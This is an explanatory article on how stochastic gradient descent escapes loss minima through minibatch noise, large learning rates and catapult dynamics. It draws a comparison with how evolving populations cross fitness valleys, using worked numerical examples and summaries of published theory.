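# Barrier crossing in stochastic gradient descent compared with valley crossing in evolving populations

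## Loss barriers, fitness valleys and what it means to reach a goal

Stochastic gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. A network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them a little at a time so that the network makes fewer errors on a set of examples. Evolution also works by small changes. Mutations alter the genes of individual organisms, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common. Either process can reach a state where every small change makes things worse, even though a better state exists further away. The worse states in between are called a loss barrier in machine learning and a fitness valley in population genetics. Each field has its own theory of how they are crossed.

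### A loss with two minima

The loss measures a network's error on the training data, and training is meant to lower it. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its loss at each w is the smaller of ½(w − 5)² and 2 + 6w². Plotted against w, the first curve forms a broad bowl and the second forms a narrow pit in the bowl's left wall. The lowest point of the bowl is at w = 5, where the loss is 0, and the lowest point of the pit is at w = 0, where the loss is 2. Between them, the curves meet at w = 1 in a crest where the loss is 8.

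Gradient descent uses only the slope (the gradient) of the loss at the current value of w. Each step multiplies that slope by a fixed number, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from w. With a small learning rate, a run that starts at w = −4, or anywhere else to the left of the crest, moves downhill into the pit and stays there. That whole stretch is the pit's basin, the set of weight settings from which small downhill steps lead to the same minimum. The barrier is the smallest rise in loss needed to get from one basin to another along a continuous path. Here it is 6 on the way out of the pit and 8 on the way back.

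A larger learning rate changes the outcome because of the curvature of the pit. Near the bottom the slope is 12w, so one step multiplies w by 1 − 12η. At η = 0.1 that factor is −0.2, and each step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it. At η = 0.2 the factor is −1.4, and each step lands farther away. A run from w = −4 with η = 0.2 goes to −2.2, then −0.76, then 1.06, which is past the crest, and from there it descends to w = 5. Its loss goes from 40.5 to 25.9, 5.5, 7.7 and 5.0, and then falls towards zero. The loss rises only once, and the run never lands on the crest, because a step of finite length can jump over it.

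The curvature at the bottom is 12 in the pit and 1 in the bowl. For a network with many weights, the equivalent measure is the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction (the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). Plain gradient descent can stay in a minimum only if the sharpness there is below 2/η. In *Stochastic learning flow*, Schmid and Murray (2026) simulated the same situation on a smoother curve with a sharp local minimum and a broad, deeper one. Their one-weight networks also started near −4. They settled in the sharp minimum with a small learning rate and escaped to the broad minimum with a larger one, without any randomness in the steps.

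Real training does have randomness. Computing the slope on all the data at every step would cost too much, so the program draws a small sample, the minibatch, and uses the slope on that. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, write the step as

new weights = old weights − η × (true gradient) − η × (random error),

where the error averages to zero and its variance shrinks in proportion to one over the batch size. This minibatch noise sometimes pushes the weights uphill, and a run of such pushes can carry them over a crest. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch strengthens the noise and makes crossing easier, as the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) puts it; how long the wait is depends on the barrier and on the strength of the noise.

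A one-dimensional picture is misleading because a path in it cannot go around a hill. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example with two minima, whose losses are close to 0.1 and 0. The straight line between them climbs to a loss of 1.102, while a curved path that passes between two hills climbs only to about 0.65. The barrier is the smallest rise over all paths, so measuring it along the straight line nearly doubles it. In a real network, a path-searching program likewise finds a low path but perhaps not the lowest, so the barrier it reports is an upper limit.

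### A valley with two mutations

A genotype is the set of gene variants an organism carries, and its fitness is the number of offspring it leaves relative to others. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) models a population of N individuals that reproduce without sex. In the simplest version of the model, the original genotype has fitness 1, a genotype with one particular mutation has fitness 1 − δ, and a genotype with that mutation and a second one has fitness 1 + s. If δ = 0.01 and s = 0.05, carriers of the first mutation alone leave 99 offspring for every 100 that the original type leaves, and carriers of both leave 105.

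Geneticists call this pattern, in which a mutation is harmful alone but useful in combination, sign epistasis. For example, a new signalling pathway in a cell may need matching changes in a receptor and the molecule that binds to it, and either change alone may do nothing or do damage.

Selection by itself removes the single mutant. Genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies caused by chance differences in who reproduces, makes a crossing possible. In the model, a mutation that has no effect on fitness and starts in one individual has a 1/N chance of spreading to the entire population. Drift can also eliminate beneficial mutations. One with a 5 per cent advantage dies out about 95 times in 100 while it is still rare.

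Weissman and colleagues distinguish two ways a population can cross a fitness valley. In sequential fixation, the harmful intermediate first spreads by chance to the whole population, which later acquires the second mutation. In stochastic tunneling, most of the population keeps the original genotype while a small lineage of single mutants happens to gain the second mutation before it dies out. Small populations tend to cross by sequential fixation and large ones by tunneling, at rates that depend on N, δ, s and the mutation rates.

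Higher fitness is better and lower loss is better, so a fitness valley is a loss barrier turned upside down. But a population contains many genotypes at once, so a few members can enter the valley while the rest stay out of it, whereas a training run has only one setting of the weights at a time.

The valley problem is much older than neural networks. Sewall Wright, a founder of theoretical population genetics, posed it in 1932 at the Sixth International Congress of Genetics, with a drawing of a hilly landscape whose height stood for fitness. As Skipper and Dietrich (2012) recount in *Sewall Wright's Adaptive Landscape*, Wright put the number of possible gene combinations at around 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and the number of separate peaks at 10⁸⁰⁰. A population that can only climb will stop at the nearest peak, however low, so he asked what conditions would let it move from peak to peak. He proposed that a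 species could do this if it were divided into small, partly isolated groups. Drift lets some groups lose fitness, selection then makes them fitter again, and selection between groups raises the fitness of the species as a whole.

R. A. Fisher had already objected in a 1931 letter that as the number of dimensions grows, the number of stable peaks falls, leaving a single peak with ridges that mutation and selection can climb unaided. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) reviews an experiment that measured the fitness of more than 260,000 variants of one enzyme in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The landscape had many local peaks, as Wright expected, but many routes led uphill to the highest one without passing through a deep valley, which is closer to Fisher's view.

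### Goals that every small step disfavors

Here a goal means only an endpoint, which may be a genotype, a setting of the weights, or any of the settings that make a network behave in a certain way. The word implies nothing about what a network wants, which is a separate debate about AI. A goal is locally disfavored if every small change toward it from the current weights raises the loss, whatever the loss at the goal itself. From the bottom of the pit, the bottom of the bowl is locally disfavored, but so is every other place, because the loss rises in all directions from a minimum. The term therefore describes only the starting point and doesn't indicate whether the goal has a high or low loss.

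A search that moves by small steps may or may not reach such a goal, depending on what lies along the way and at the end. Whether noise or a large step changes the outcome depends on the same things. There are three cases to distinguish.

**The intermediates are worse and the end is better.** This is the move from pit to bowl, or from fitness 1 through 1 − δ to 1 + s. Small downhill steps without noise never complete it, but noise can, as can a step long enough to clear the crest. Training does not necessarily find the low-loss regions that exist. Yu and Morozov trained four small networks on images of handwritten digits, both by stochastic gradient descent and by a method that also uses curvature. The second method settled in deeper minima that gradient descent did not reach. In most of the networks, those minima did worse on unseen images, so missing them did little harm in practice. The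 comparison does not establish that barriers kept gradient descent out.

**The intermediates are neutral.** When δ is zero, the valley becomes a plateau. The goal is then no longer disfavored, since the first steps don't reduce fitness, but nothing draws the search toward it either. Sergey Gavrilets proposed a whole landscape of roughly this kind, which Skipper and Dietrich also describe. Every gene combination in it has fitness 0 or 1, and those with fitness 0 are holes in otherwise passable ground.

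A search can be slow even without barriers. Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of network that combines its inputs pair by pair up a branching tree. They prove that if the network can represent the target, then every setting that is not yet optimal has a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises. Gradient descent nevertheless cannot efficiently learn parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among certain inputs is odd. At one half-learned setting, for n inputs, the loss falls by at most a constant times the distance moved raised to the power n/2 + 1. With 16 inputs, a move of length 0.1 lowers the loss by at most a billionth, times that constant. The loss does slope downhill there, but so slightly that over small distances it is almost a plateau. Noise can move the weights, but finding the way down may still require many of them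 to change together in the right combination.

**The end itself has higher loss.** This is the trip from bowl to pit, over a barrier of 8 to a final loss of 2. The equivalent in a population is a double mutant with fitness below 1. Noise isn't directed toward lower loss, and Furman and colleagues warn that large fluctuations can also move the weights to regions of higher loss. Similarly, in a small enough population, drift can fix a harmful mutation even when no benefit follows.

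Large steps can also move a run from a lower minimum to a higher one, even without noise. The limit of 2/η applies to a minimum's sharpness, regardless of its depth. If the bowl in the example is raised by 3, its bottom lies at 3 while the pit's bottom stays at 2. A run from w = −4 with η = 0.2 still bounces out of the pit, after two more swings, and settles in the bowl. It ends at the higher loss because the bowl is broad. So a higher final loss does not rule out a goal. The bottom of the pit is now the lowest point on the curve, but at this learning rate a run can stay in the pit only if it lands exactly on that point.

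### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Crossing rates derived from mathematical theory are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. Furman and colleagues obtain a simple escape law by assuming that the noise is equally strong in every direction, which they call unrealistic. Weissman and colleagues mostly analyze mutations that must occur in one fixed order.

An experimenter can also build a trap deliberately and measure how long a network takes to escape. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which concerns grokking (a late, sudden improvement on unseen data), describes a network caught in a poor minimum in a 170-dimensional space. The loss along the lowest path out rose by only about 0.003, but the escape times, measured over a tenfold range of learning rates, fitted a barrier of about 0.15, some fifty times higher.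 An experiment like this can establish that noise carries a network across a barrier, and it shows that the height of the lowest path can be far from the barrier height that determines the escape time. It cannot show how often ordinary training meets such a trap.

Researchers compare networks after ordinary training and measure the loss barriers between them. These measurements describe the loss between the trained networks, not the route that either run took. Logs of very large training runs record when the loss jumped and recovered, but the loss curve alone does not show whether the weights returned to their old basin. Checking this would require saved copies of the weights from before and after the jump.

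Biologists can replay evolution in the laboratory, compare genomes, or map thousands of genotypes one by one. A map shows which routes exist under the test conditions. Li and colleagues caution that such tests often measure growth, or a molecular stand-in for fitness, in a simplified setting, so a route open in the laboratory may be closed in nature. Comparing genomes can show what happened, but a harmful, short-lived intermediate may have left no descendants to sequence.

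## Theory: how minibatch noise carries training over a barrier

In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers calculated how long a particle jostled by heat stays in a dip before it escapes over the surrounding ridge. Machine-learning theorists have borrowed his formula, treating the weights as the particle, the loss as the height and minibatch noise as the heat. In this model the wait grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, so a modest change in learning rate or batch size can determine whether a run crosses it. Unlike heat, though, minibatch noise is stronger in some directions than in others and fades as the loss falls, which affects both the wait and the basin where a run ends up.

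### Learning rate, batch size and temperature

The slope of the loss varies across training examples with variance σ², so the average slope over a minibatch of B examples has a random error with variance σ²/B. Each update multiplies this error by the learning rate η, which adds a random change with variance η²σ²/B to the weights.

Over k steps on an even slope, the downhill moves add up to kη times the slope. The pushes partly cancel each other, and their variances add up to kη²σ²/B. With t standing for kη, the downhill movement is t times the slope, and the variance of the random movement is t times ησ²/B. For the same downhill progress, then, the amount of random wandering depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Half of ησ²/B is the effective temperature:

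D = ησ²/(2B).

The strength of the minibatch noise is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size. When the learning rate is small, the separate steps approximate a continuous random motion. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write this motion as a stochastic differential equation. Most of the theory starts from an equation of this kind.

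With η = 0.1, B = 100 and σ² = 20, the temperature is 0.01. At the bottom of a basin, the slope pulls the weight back while the noise spreads it out, and the two balance when the variance of the weight equals the temperature divided by the curvature. If the curvature is 1, the weight typically strays about 0.1 from the minimum. To cross a barrier of height 0.1, it must stray more than four times as far, which takes a rare series of pushes in the same direction.

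### Kramers' formula

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, derive the average wait, first for noise that is equally strong everywhere and in every direction. They begin with the distribution of the weights inside the basin. Once the weights have settled there, the chance of finding them near a given point falls off as exp(−rise in loss/D). In the example, the barrier is ten times the temperature, so the weights are about 22,000 times less likely to be near the crest than near the bottom. Multiplying the density at the crest by the speed at which weights cross it gives the escape rate. For a single weight, the average wait is

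τ = 2π/√(h_a h_b) × exp(ΔL/D),

where ΔL is the barrier, h_a is the curvature at the minimum and h_b is the size of the downward curvature at the crest. If both curvatures are 1, τ is about 138,000. That is in units of t, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the wait is 1.4 million steps.

Doubling the batch size halves the temperature and raises the exponent from 10 to 20. This makes the wait another 22,000 times longer, about 30 billion steps, and each step uses twice as many examples. Doubling the learning rate instead of the batch size lowers the exponent from 10 to 5 and shortens the wait to under 5,000 steps.

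With many weights, the way out of a basin usually leads over a saddle, a point where the loss curves down along the route and up in all other directions. The wait then also depends on how narrow the saddle is compared with the basin. If the saddle curves four times as strongly as the basin in each of 100 other directions, the wait is 2¹⁰⁰ times as long, equivalent to raising the barrier by about 69 times the temperature. Having several ways out shortens the wait because their rates add up, so with ten identical saddles the wait is a tenth as long as with one.

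The derivation works only if the weights settle into the basin long before they leave it, so it describes slow escapes over barriers several times higher than the temperature. Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025) prove in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* that when η/B is small, weights that start in a bowl-shaped region first settle near its minimum, and random escape comes later.

Barbieri and colleagues also drop the requirement that the noise reach every direction, which large networks cannot meet. At any one point, the noise spans fewer directions than there are training examples, so a network with a million weights and 60,000 training images has more than 940,000 directions without noise. They prove that noise of some minimum strength along a single direction is enough to make the average escape time finite. Their upper bound on that time grows exponentially with B/η, but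 their lower bound grows only in proportion to B/η. Exponential growth in the escape time is therefore well founded for noise that reaches every direction, but these bounds don't settle whether it also holds for the noise in large networks.

### Stronger noise in sharp directions

When a weight strongly affects the network's outputs, the loss tends to curve more sharply along that weight, and the slopes of individual examples tend to differ more from each other. These differences cause minibatch noise, so the noise is strongest in the sharpest directions. Near a minimum that fits the data well, the noise's covariance (the table of its variances and correlations) is roughly the Hessian divided by the batch size. Xie and colleagues compared the two for a small network trained on handwritten digits and found a correlation of up to 0.999.

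Zhu and colleagues calculated how much this alignment helps by finding how fast the average loss rises when a run starts exactly at a minimum. Each direction contributes its curvature times the variance of the noise along it, so noise in flat directions adds little. Suppose a minimum has one direction with curvature 100 and 999 directions with curvature 0.01. If the noise variance is proportional to curvature, the loss at first rises about 830 times as fast as it would if the same total variance were spread evenly. At a minimum with the same curvature in all directions, the alignment makes no difference.

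A fast initial rise is not yet an escape. Xie and colleagues therefore repeated Kramers' calculation with noise proportional to curvature, and obtained

τ = (2π/h_b) × exp[(2BΔL/η) × (s/h_a + (1 − s)/h_b)].

Here h_a and h_b are the curvatures along the escape route, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route. If both curvatures equal h, the exponent is 2BΔL/(ηh), which is 10 when B = 100, η = 0.1, ΔL = 0.05 and h = 10.

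Halving both curvatures now raises the exponent to 20 and makes the wait about 44,000 times as long, whereas under uniform noise it would only double the wait. This sensitivity to sharpness is the basis for the claim that stochastic gradient descent strongly favors flat minima. However, the formula assumes that the alignment holds all the way up to the saddle, where the evidence for it is weaker than near a minimum.

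Minibatch noise can favor a flatter minimum over a sharper one with lower loss. In the earlier example of the narrow pit and the broad bowl, raising the bowl by 3 puts its minimum at 3, while the pit's is at 2. The crest between them is then at 10.3, which is 8.3 above the bottom of the pit and 7.3 above that of the bowl. Under weak uniform noise, a run would eventually spend most of its time in the pit, which has both the lower loss and the higher barrier.

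If the noise is proportional to curvature, its temperature is twelve times as high in the pit as in the bowl. The exponent of the waiting time is then about 1.4 × B/η in the pit and 14.6 × B/η in the bowl. Xie and colleagues show that the share of time a very long run spends in each basin is proportional to the waiting time there, so the run spends nearly all its time in the bowl. Minibatch noise can thus carry training over the barrier from the pit to the bowl and leave it there, even though the bowl has a higher loss.

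The alignment of the noise with curvature also affects the route. Xie and colleagues cite work that found almost flat paths between the minima of deep networks. A perfectly flat path has no barrier, but there is also no noise along it, so the weights hardly move in that direction. They are more likely to leave a minimum over a saddle in a direction of high curvature, even if that saddle is higher. The noise hardly pushes the weights toward a minimum that lies outside the few sharp directions.

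### Corrections for steps of finite length

In the last example, the learning rate times the curvature is 1, half the stability limit of 2 discussed in the next section. At this value, treating training as continuous motion is already a poor approximation.

*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2021) derives the variance of a weight around a minimum for discrete steps in a basin with constant curvature h. At learning rate η, this variance is 2/(2 − ηh) times the value from continuous-time theory, a factor of 2 when ηh = 1 and 20 when ηh = 1.9. In simulations with a single weight, the measured variance closely matched the new formula up to the stability limit at ηh = 2, while the continuous-time theory underestimated it by more and more as ηh increased.

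The wider swings also make the weights escape sooner. Liu and colleagues multiply the minimum's contribution to the exponent of the escape time by 1 − ηh/2. If the minimum and the saddle contribute equally in the example, the exponent falls from 10 to 7.5. This and a change in the factor multiplying the exponential make escape about 17 times as fast. Their simulated escape rates had the predicted shape, but the theoretical curve had to be multiplied by a fitted constant to match them. The correction also assumes that the curvature is constant along the first part of the escape route and then switches to its value at the saddle, which may not be true of real loss surfaces.

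### Weaker noise at low loss

With a squared-error loss, the noise varies within a basin, although the formulas so far treat it as constant. The gradient for one example is the network's error on that example times the gradient of the network's output, so when the errors shrink, the gradients and the differences between minibatches shrink too. In *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) conclude that the variance of the noise near a minimum is proportional to the loss. They found this proportionality in two image networks in the later part of training, but not early on.

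The temperature thus rises as the weights climb. What counts for escape is the slope divided by the temperature, and when the temperature is proportional to the loss L, this ratio is proportional to the slope of log L. The height of the barrier must therefore be measured on a logarithmic scale, so that the ratio of the loss at the saddle to the loss at the minimum takes the place of the difference. The wait grows as

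(loss at saddle/loss at minimum)^p, with p = B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2,

where h is the curvature at the minimum along the escape route and n is the number of sharp directions.

If the loss at the saddle is twice the loss at the minimum, an exponent of 10 lengthens the wait by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If n is 2, doubling the batch size doubles the exponent to 20, and the factor becomes about a million. The wait is still exponential in batch size over learning rate, as in Kramers' formula, but it depends on the ratio of the two losses instead of the difference between them. With an exponent of 10, a climb from 1.0 to 1.1 multiplies the wait by 2.6, while a climb of the same height from 0.01 to 0.11 multiplies it by 26 billion.

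When the loss is exactly zero, the network fits every example perfectly, so the minibatch noise disappears and escape is impossible. A network whose training data contain contradictory or ambiguous labels can't reach zero loss, so some noise remains. More generally, a barrier of a given height is much easier to cross from a minimum with mediocre loss than from one with very low loss.

A minimum's stability also depends on n, its number of sharp directions. If n exceeds 2(B/(ηh) + 1), the exponent is negative, which Mori and colleagues interpret as meaning that the minimum is unstable. By this criterion, when B/(ηh) = 10, a stable minimum can have at most 22 sharp directions, however low its loss.

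These results assume that the size of an example's error is unrelated to the gradient of the network's output on that example, an approximation that held well in a test on handwritten digits. They also assume that the sharp directions stay the same throughout the basin and that the steps are small. In the network that Mori and colleagues used to test the escape law, the largest curvature was 95.6, so at a learning rate of 0.01 the product of the two is already close to 1. They timed how long the loss took to reach a threshold and did not observe a crossing between basins.

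Many networks train with cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. For this loss, Mori and colleagues found that the variance of the noise was only roughly proportional to the loss in the middle of training. At low loss, the variance fell with the square of the loss, which would make escape from a minimum with very low loss even slower.

### The dispute over rare large pushes

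All the waiting times above assume noise that follows a bell curve, so a crossing requires many ordinary pushes in a row. If very large pushes are common enough, one of them can move the weights out of the basin. Statisticians call such noise heavy-tailed and often describe it by an index α, which is 2 for the bell curve and lower for heavier tails. According to *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2019), the time to leave a basin under such noise depends on α and the width of the basin, but not on the height of the barrier. Doubling the barrier's height at the same width would then leave the wait unchanged, whereas in Kramers' example it multiplies the wait by 22,000.

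The evidence for heavy tails came largely from measurements that Simsekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban published in 2019. Xie and colleagues object that these measurements pooled the noise of all the weights in a network. Suppose the noise of each weight follows a bell curve, with a width of 1 for most weights and 100 for a few. A histogram of all the weights together will have a narrow peak and long tails, even though the noise of each individual weight does not have long tails. When Xie and colleagues instead compared the noise across minibatches, it looked close to a bell curve for batches larger than 16.

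Pooling can't be the whole explanation. *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) includes histograms for single weights in ResNet34, a widely used image network, and these are also far from a bell curve. The answer may therefore depend on the network, the layer and the batch size. Xie and colleagues leave open the case of batch sizes close to one, where too few examples are averaged to produce a bell curve.

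The mathematical model of heavy tails is also in dispute. The usual α-stable distribution has infinite variance whenever α is below 2, while real gradients are finite. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls this a strong assumption and extends the analysis to heavy tails with finite variance and to gradient clipping, which caps the size of a step. If the cap is low enough, no single step can cross a wide basin, and an escape needs several large steps close together. So when training uses clipping, the width of a basin still matters under heavy-tailed noise, even if its height matters less.

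### The deepest trap on the way

Leaving one basin is not the same as reaching a particular place. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, estimate how long training takes to get close to the lowest point of the whole loss surface. They use large deviations theory, the mathematics of very unlikely events, which assigns a cost to every path that climbs against the slope. The average number of steps is roughly

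exp(E/η),

where E depends on the loss surface, the noise and the starting point. To calculate it, they draw a network of all the minima and saddles. Each link has a cost. Going downhill is free, and with uniform noise the cost of going uphill is twice the climb divided by the variance of the noise.

E depends on more than the easiest route. In the main example, a run starts in the middle of three basins, with the lowest minimum on one side and a trap on the other. The trap is deeper than the starting basin but shallower than the lowest minimum. The average time to reach the lowest minimum depends on the climb out of the trap, even though a run can get there without entering the trap.

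The average time to reach the lowest minimum can be very long even when a run has a good chance of getting there quickly. Suppose that the passes on both sides of the starting basin are equally easy to cross and lie 4 times the temperature above the basin's bottom, while the bottom of the trap lies 10 times the temperature below the passes. About half of the runs go straight to the lowest minimum, and the exponential factor in their time is about 55. The others first fall into the trap, where the factor is 22,000, so they dominate the average. In simulations of their example, with 500 runs at each learning rate, Azizian and colleagues saw two clusters of times, one for the direct route and one for the detour. The average grew exponentially with 1/η, as the theory predicts.

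For certain networks, every minimum is provably as low as the lowest one. E is then zero, and the time no longer grows exponentially as the learning rate falls. Minibatch noise also conflicts with some of the theory's conditions. The theory requires noise in every direction at every point, but large networks have many directions without any. Its basic form also rules out heavy-tailed noise.

### Noise that holds training at a higher loss

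Noise usually helps the weights leave a point, but it can also keep them there. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one weight, w. The loss on a single training example is xw²/2, where x is 1 for half of the examples and −2 for the other half. The average loss is −w²/4, which has a maximum at w = 0. Gradient descent on all the data moves away from this maximum.

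With one example per step, each step multiplies w by 1 − ηx. At a learning rate of 0.8, the factor is either 0.2 or 2.6. Two steps, one of each kind, multiply w by 0.52, so a typical run shrinks toward the hilltop. But averaged over many runs, w grows by 40 per cent per step, because a few runs draw the larger factor many times and end up very far away. Anyone who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that training escapes.

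In general, the weight is drawn to the hilltop when the average of ln|1 − ηx| is negative. In this example, the average is negative for learning rates between 0.5 and about 1.28, and at lower rates the weight escapes. Ziyin and colleagues also added a term that creates a minimum on either side of the hilltop, at about ±0.7. In their simulations at η = 0.8, no run settled in either minimum, although many started close to one.

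At the hilltop, w = 0, the slope is zero for every example, so the minibatch noise vanishes. Updates near that point are small, so a run that gets close is unlikely to leave. Theorems that guarantee escape from such points typically assume that the noise doesn't vanish there.

The same thing can happen in a neural network with only one hidden unit and two weights. Ziyin and colleagues trained such a network on an input whose label was −1 or 2 with equal probability. At a learning rate of 0.001, the runs reached the lowest possible loss, 2.25. At 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at a saddle with a loss of 2.5, and slightly above that rate training diverged.

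Larger networks contain points of this kind because of their symmetries. If two hidden units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, every minibatch gives them identical gradients, so they remain identical however noisy the training is. The network is then effectively smaller, because the two units act as one. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) studies such sets of weights, which training cannot leave once it enters them, and derives conditions under which noise attracts the weights to them. The attracting point can be a saddle. Noise does lead to a worse loss here, but the endpoint is a simpler network in which the differences between units have disappeared. The mechanism gives no reason to expect attraction to an arbitrary point with a higher loss.

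Ziyin and colleagues also show that training does not always favor flat minima. They construct a surface with two flat and two sharper minima, where the noise acts along only one direction and vanishes at the sharper pair. If the noise is strong enough, training either never settles or settles in the sharper minima, which here are also the deeper ones. So flatness helps keep the weights in place only if the noise is weaker where the surface is flatter.

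These constructions, which their designers call toy examples, use a constant and often large learning rate. Ziyin and colleagues offer indirect evidence from larger networks, where the loss often still curves downward in some directions at the end of training. Noise could be holding the weights at a saddle, or the weights may simply not have left it yet.

### Training conditions that change during the wait

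A formula for the average time to cross a barrier assumes that the loss surface and the temperature stay fixed until the crossing. In practice both change. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, notes that the mix of data can shift during training and that the learning rate follows a schedule, which limits the theorems that apply.

A learning rate schedule can drastically change the chance of a noise-driven crossing. In the first example, where the average wait is 1.4 million steps, a run of a million steps has a roughly even chance of crossing. Halving the learning rate after that run reduces the chance of crossing in the next million steps to about 1 in 60,000, so almost all crossings of such a barrier would happen before the drop.

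Most of the formulas describe plain stochastic gradient descent, but many networks are trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight according to its recent gradients. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that Adam has a weaker bias toward flat minima than stochastic gradient descent does. In another of Ziyin and colleagues' hilltop examples, Adam converged to the hilltop without momentum (an average of recent gradients). With momentum, it stayed away from the hilltop but did not reach the minimum either. Escape times therefore have to be calculated separately for each method.

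Finally, there may be no barrier to cross. In the tree tensor networks that Furman and colleagues studied, a local minimum that is not global can't have the smallest weights that compute its function. Parity is slow to learn in these networks because of the near-plateau described earlier, and Kramers' formula does not give the time needed to find the way down from it.

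## Theory: how large steps and learning-rate schedules move training between basins

Large steps can increase the loss even without minibatch noise when the loss curvature is too high for the learning rate. The weights may then settle in a flatter part of the same valley or land in a different basin. The training loss can show the same spike in both cases, and papers often call both an escape from a sharp minimum, but only a move to a different basin crosses a barrier.

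### The threshold at 2/η

In the one-weight example with the pit and the bowl, each step inside the pit multiplied the distance from the bottom by 1 − 12η. For a general curvature S, the factor is 1 − ηS. When ηS is exactly 2, each step ends equally far from the bottom on the other side, and when ηS is above 2, each step ends farther out than the one before. At ηS = 2.1, the distance grows by 10 per cent per step, so after 24 steps the distance is about ten times as large and the loss about a hundred times as large. The direction with the largest curvature becomes unstable first, so the limit of 2/η applies to the sharpness.

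Real loss surfaces are not simple bowls, but the same threshold determines whether a step raises the loss. For a full-batch step of length d, Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, shows that

change in loss = −d²/η + ½rd²,

where r is a weighted average of the curvature along the step. The slope at the starting point produces the fall of d²/η, and the curvature along the way takes back ½rd². The loss therefore rises when r is above 2/η. The formula compares only the two ends of the step, so a step that jumps over a crest can still lower the loss.

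### A spike that stays in its valley

A network with two weights can show the effect. Its loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, so any two weights whose product is 1 fit perfectly. These minima form the floor of a curved valley that runs from large w₁ and small w₂ through (1, 1) to small w₁ and large w₂. On the floor, the curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂², which has its minimum of 2 at (1, 1) and rises toward both ends. No barrier separates points on the floor, so the whole valley counts as one basin.

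Farid started gradient descent near (1.6, 0.4) with a learning rate of 0.95. The curvature there is 2.74, above the threshold of 2.11. Very small steps would lead to a nearby point on the floor with a curvature of about 3.1, where a learning rate of 0.95 is unstable. The run instead overshot to about (1.74, 0.95) and then to (1.16, −0.13), while the loss climbed from 0.064 to 0.21 and then to 0.66. The next step brought the loss down to about 0.01. The weights settled near (0.95, 1.05), where the curvature is 2.01, just under the threshold.

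The bouncing moves the weights toward the flat middle of the valley. If e is the error w₁w₂ − 1, each step multiplies the difference between the two weights by 1 + ηe. When the error swings between +a and −a, two steps multiply the difference by 1 − η²a². For moderate swings this factor is less than 1, so the weights become more equal and the curvature falls.

The loss has a second valley where both weights are negative. Any continuous path to it must take one of the weights through zero, where the loss is 0.5, so the barrier between the valleys is 0.5. The loss in Farid's run spiked to 0.66, above the barrier, but the run still returned to the same valley. It never crossed the line w₁ + w₂ = 0, which divides the two basins.

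A run can also change valleys without a spike in the loss. Small steps from (1.45, 1.45), where the loss is 0.61, lead down to (1, 1). At a learning rate of 0.95, the first step instead goes to about (−0.07, −0.07), where the loss is 0.50, and the run ends at (−1, −1). The loss never exceeds its starting value. In this example the minus signs cancel, so the crossing changes the weights without changing the function the network computes.

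An unstable run leaves its basin if it clears the crest before it reaches a stretch flat enough for its learning rate. In the pit of the earlier one-weight example, the curvature is 12 everywhere, so a run with too large a learning rate bounces until it clears the crest. The two-weight valley has a flatter stretch along its floor, so a run there can become stable without leaving the basin.

### The catapult

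Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, worked out the same process for a wide network. They replaced the two weights with two layers, u and v, of n weights each. The network's output f is u·v/√n and its target is 0, so the loss is f²/2. The curvature λ is the sum of all the squared weights divided by n. Gradient descent changes the two quantities by exactly these rules:

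new f = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) × f,

new λ = λ + (ηf²/n) × (ηλ − 4).

With a learning rate η = 1, curvature λ = 2.5, width n of one million and starting output f = 1, f²/n is negligible at first, so λ barely changes and f grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, with alternating sign. At that rate, f would reach 1,000 after about 17 steps and the loss would be a million times its initial value, but f²/n stops being negligible before then. When it reaches 0.1, a single step lowers λ by 0.15. λ keeps falling until ηλ is below 2, and then f shrinks and the loss goes to zero.

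Training behaves differently in three ranges of learning rate. Below 2/λ, the curvature hardly changes and the loss falls. Between 2/λ and 4/λ, the run goes through a catapult and ends at a flatter minimum. Above 4/λ, the curvature and the loss both rise, and training diverges. In experiments on networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, Lewkowycz and colleagues found that the upper limit is closer to 12/λ. The number of steps before the curvature drops grows only with the logarithm of the network's width, so the catapult is usually over within about the first hundred steps.

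In this model a catapult cannot move training to a different basin, because there is only one. A perfect fit requires f = 0, and shrinking all the weights to zero keeps f at 0, so a path of zero loss joins any two minima. The flatter minimum could therefore be reached without any increase in loss. The large learning rate drives training toward it, whereas gradient descent with small steps does not favor any point over others of equal loss.

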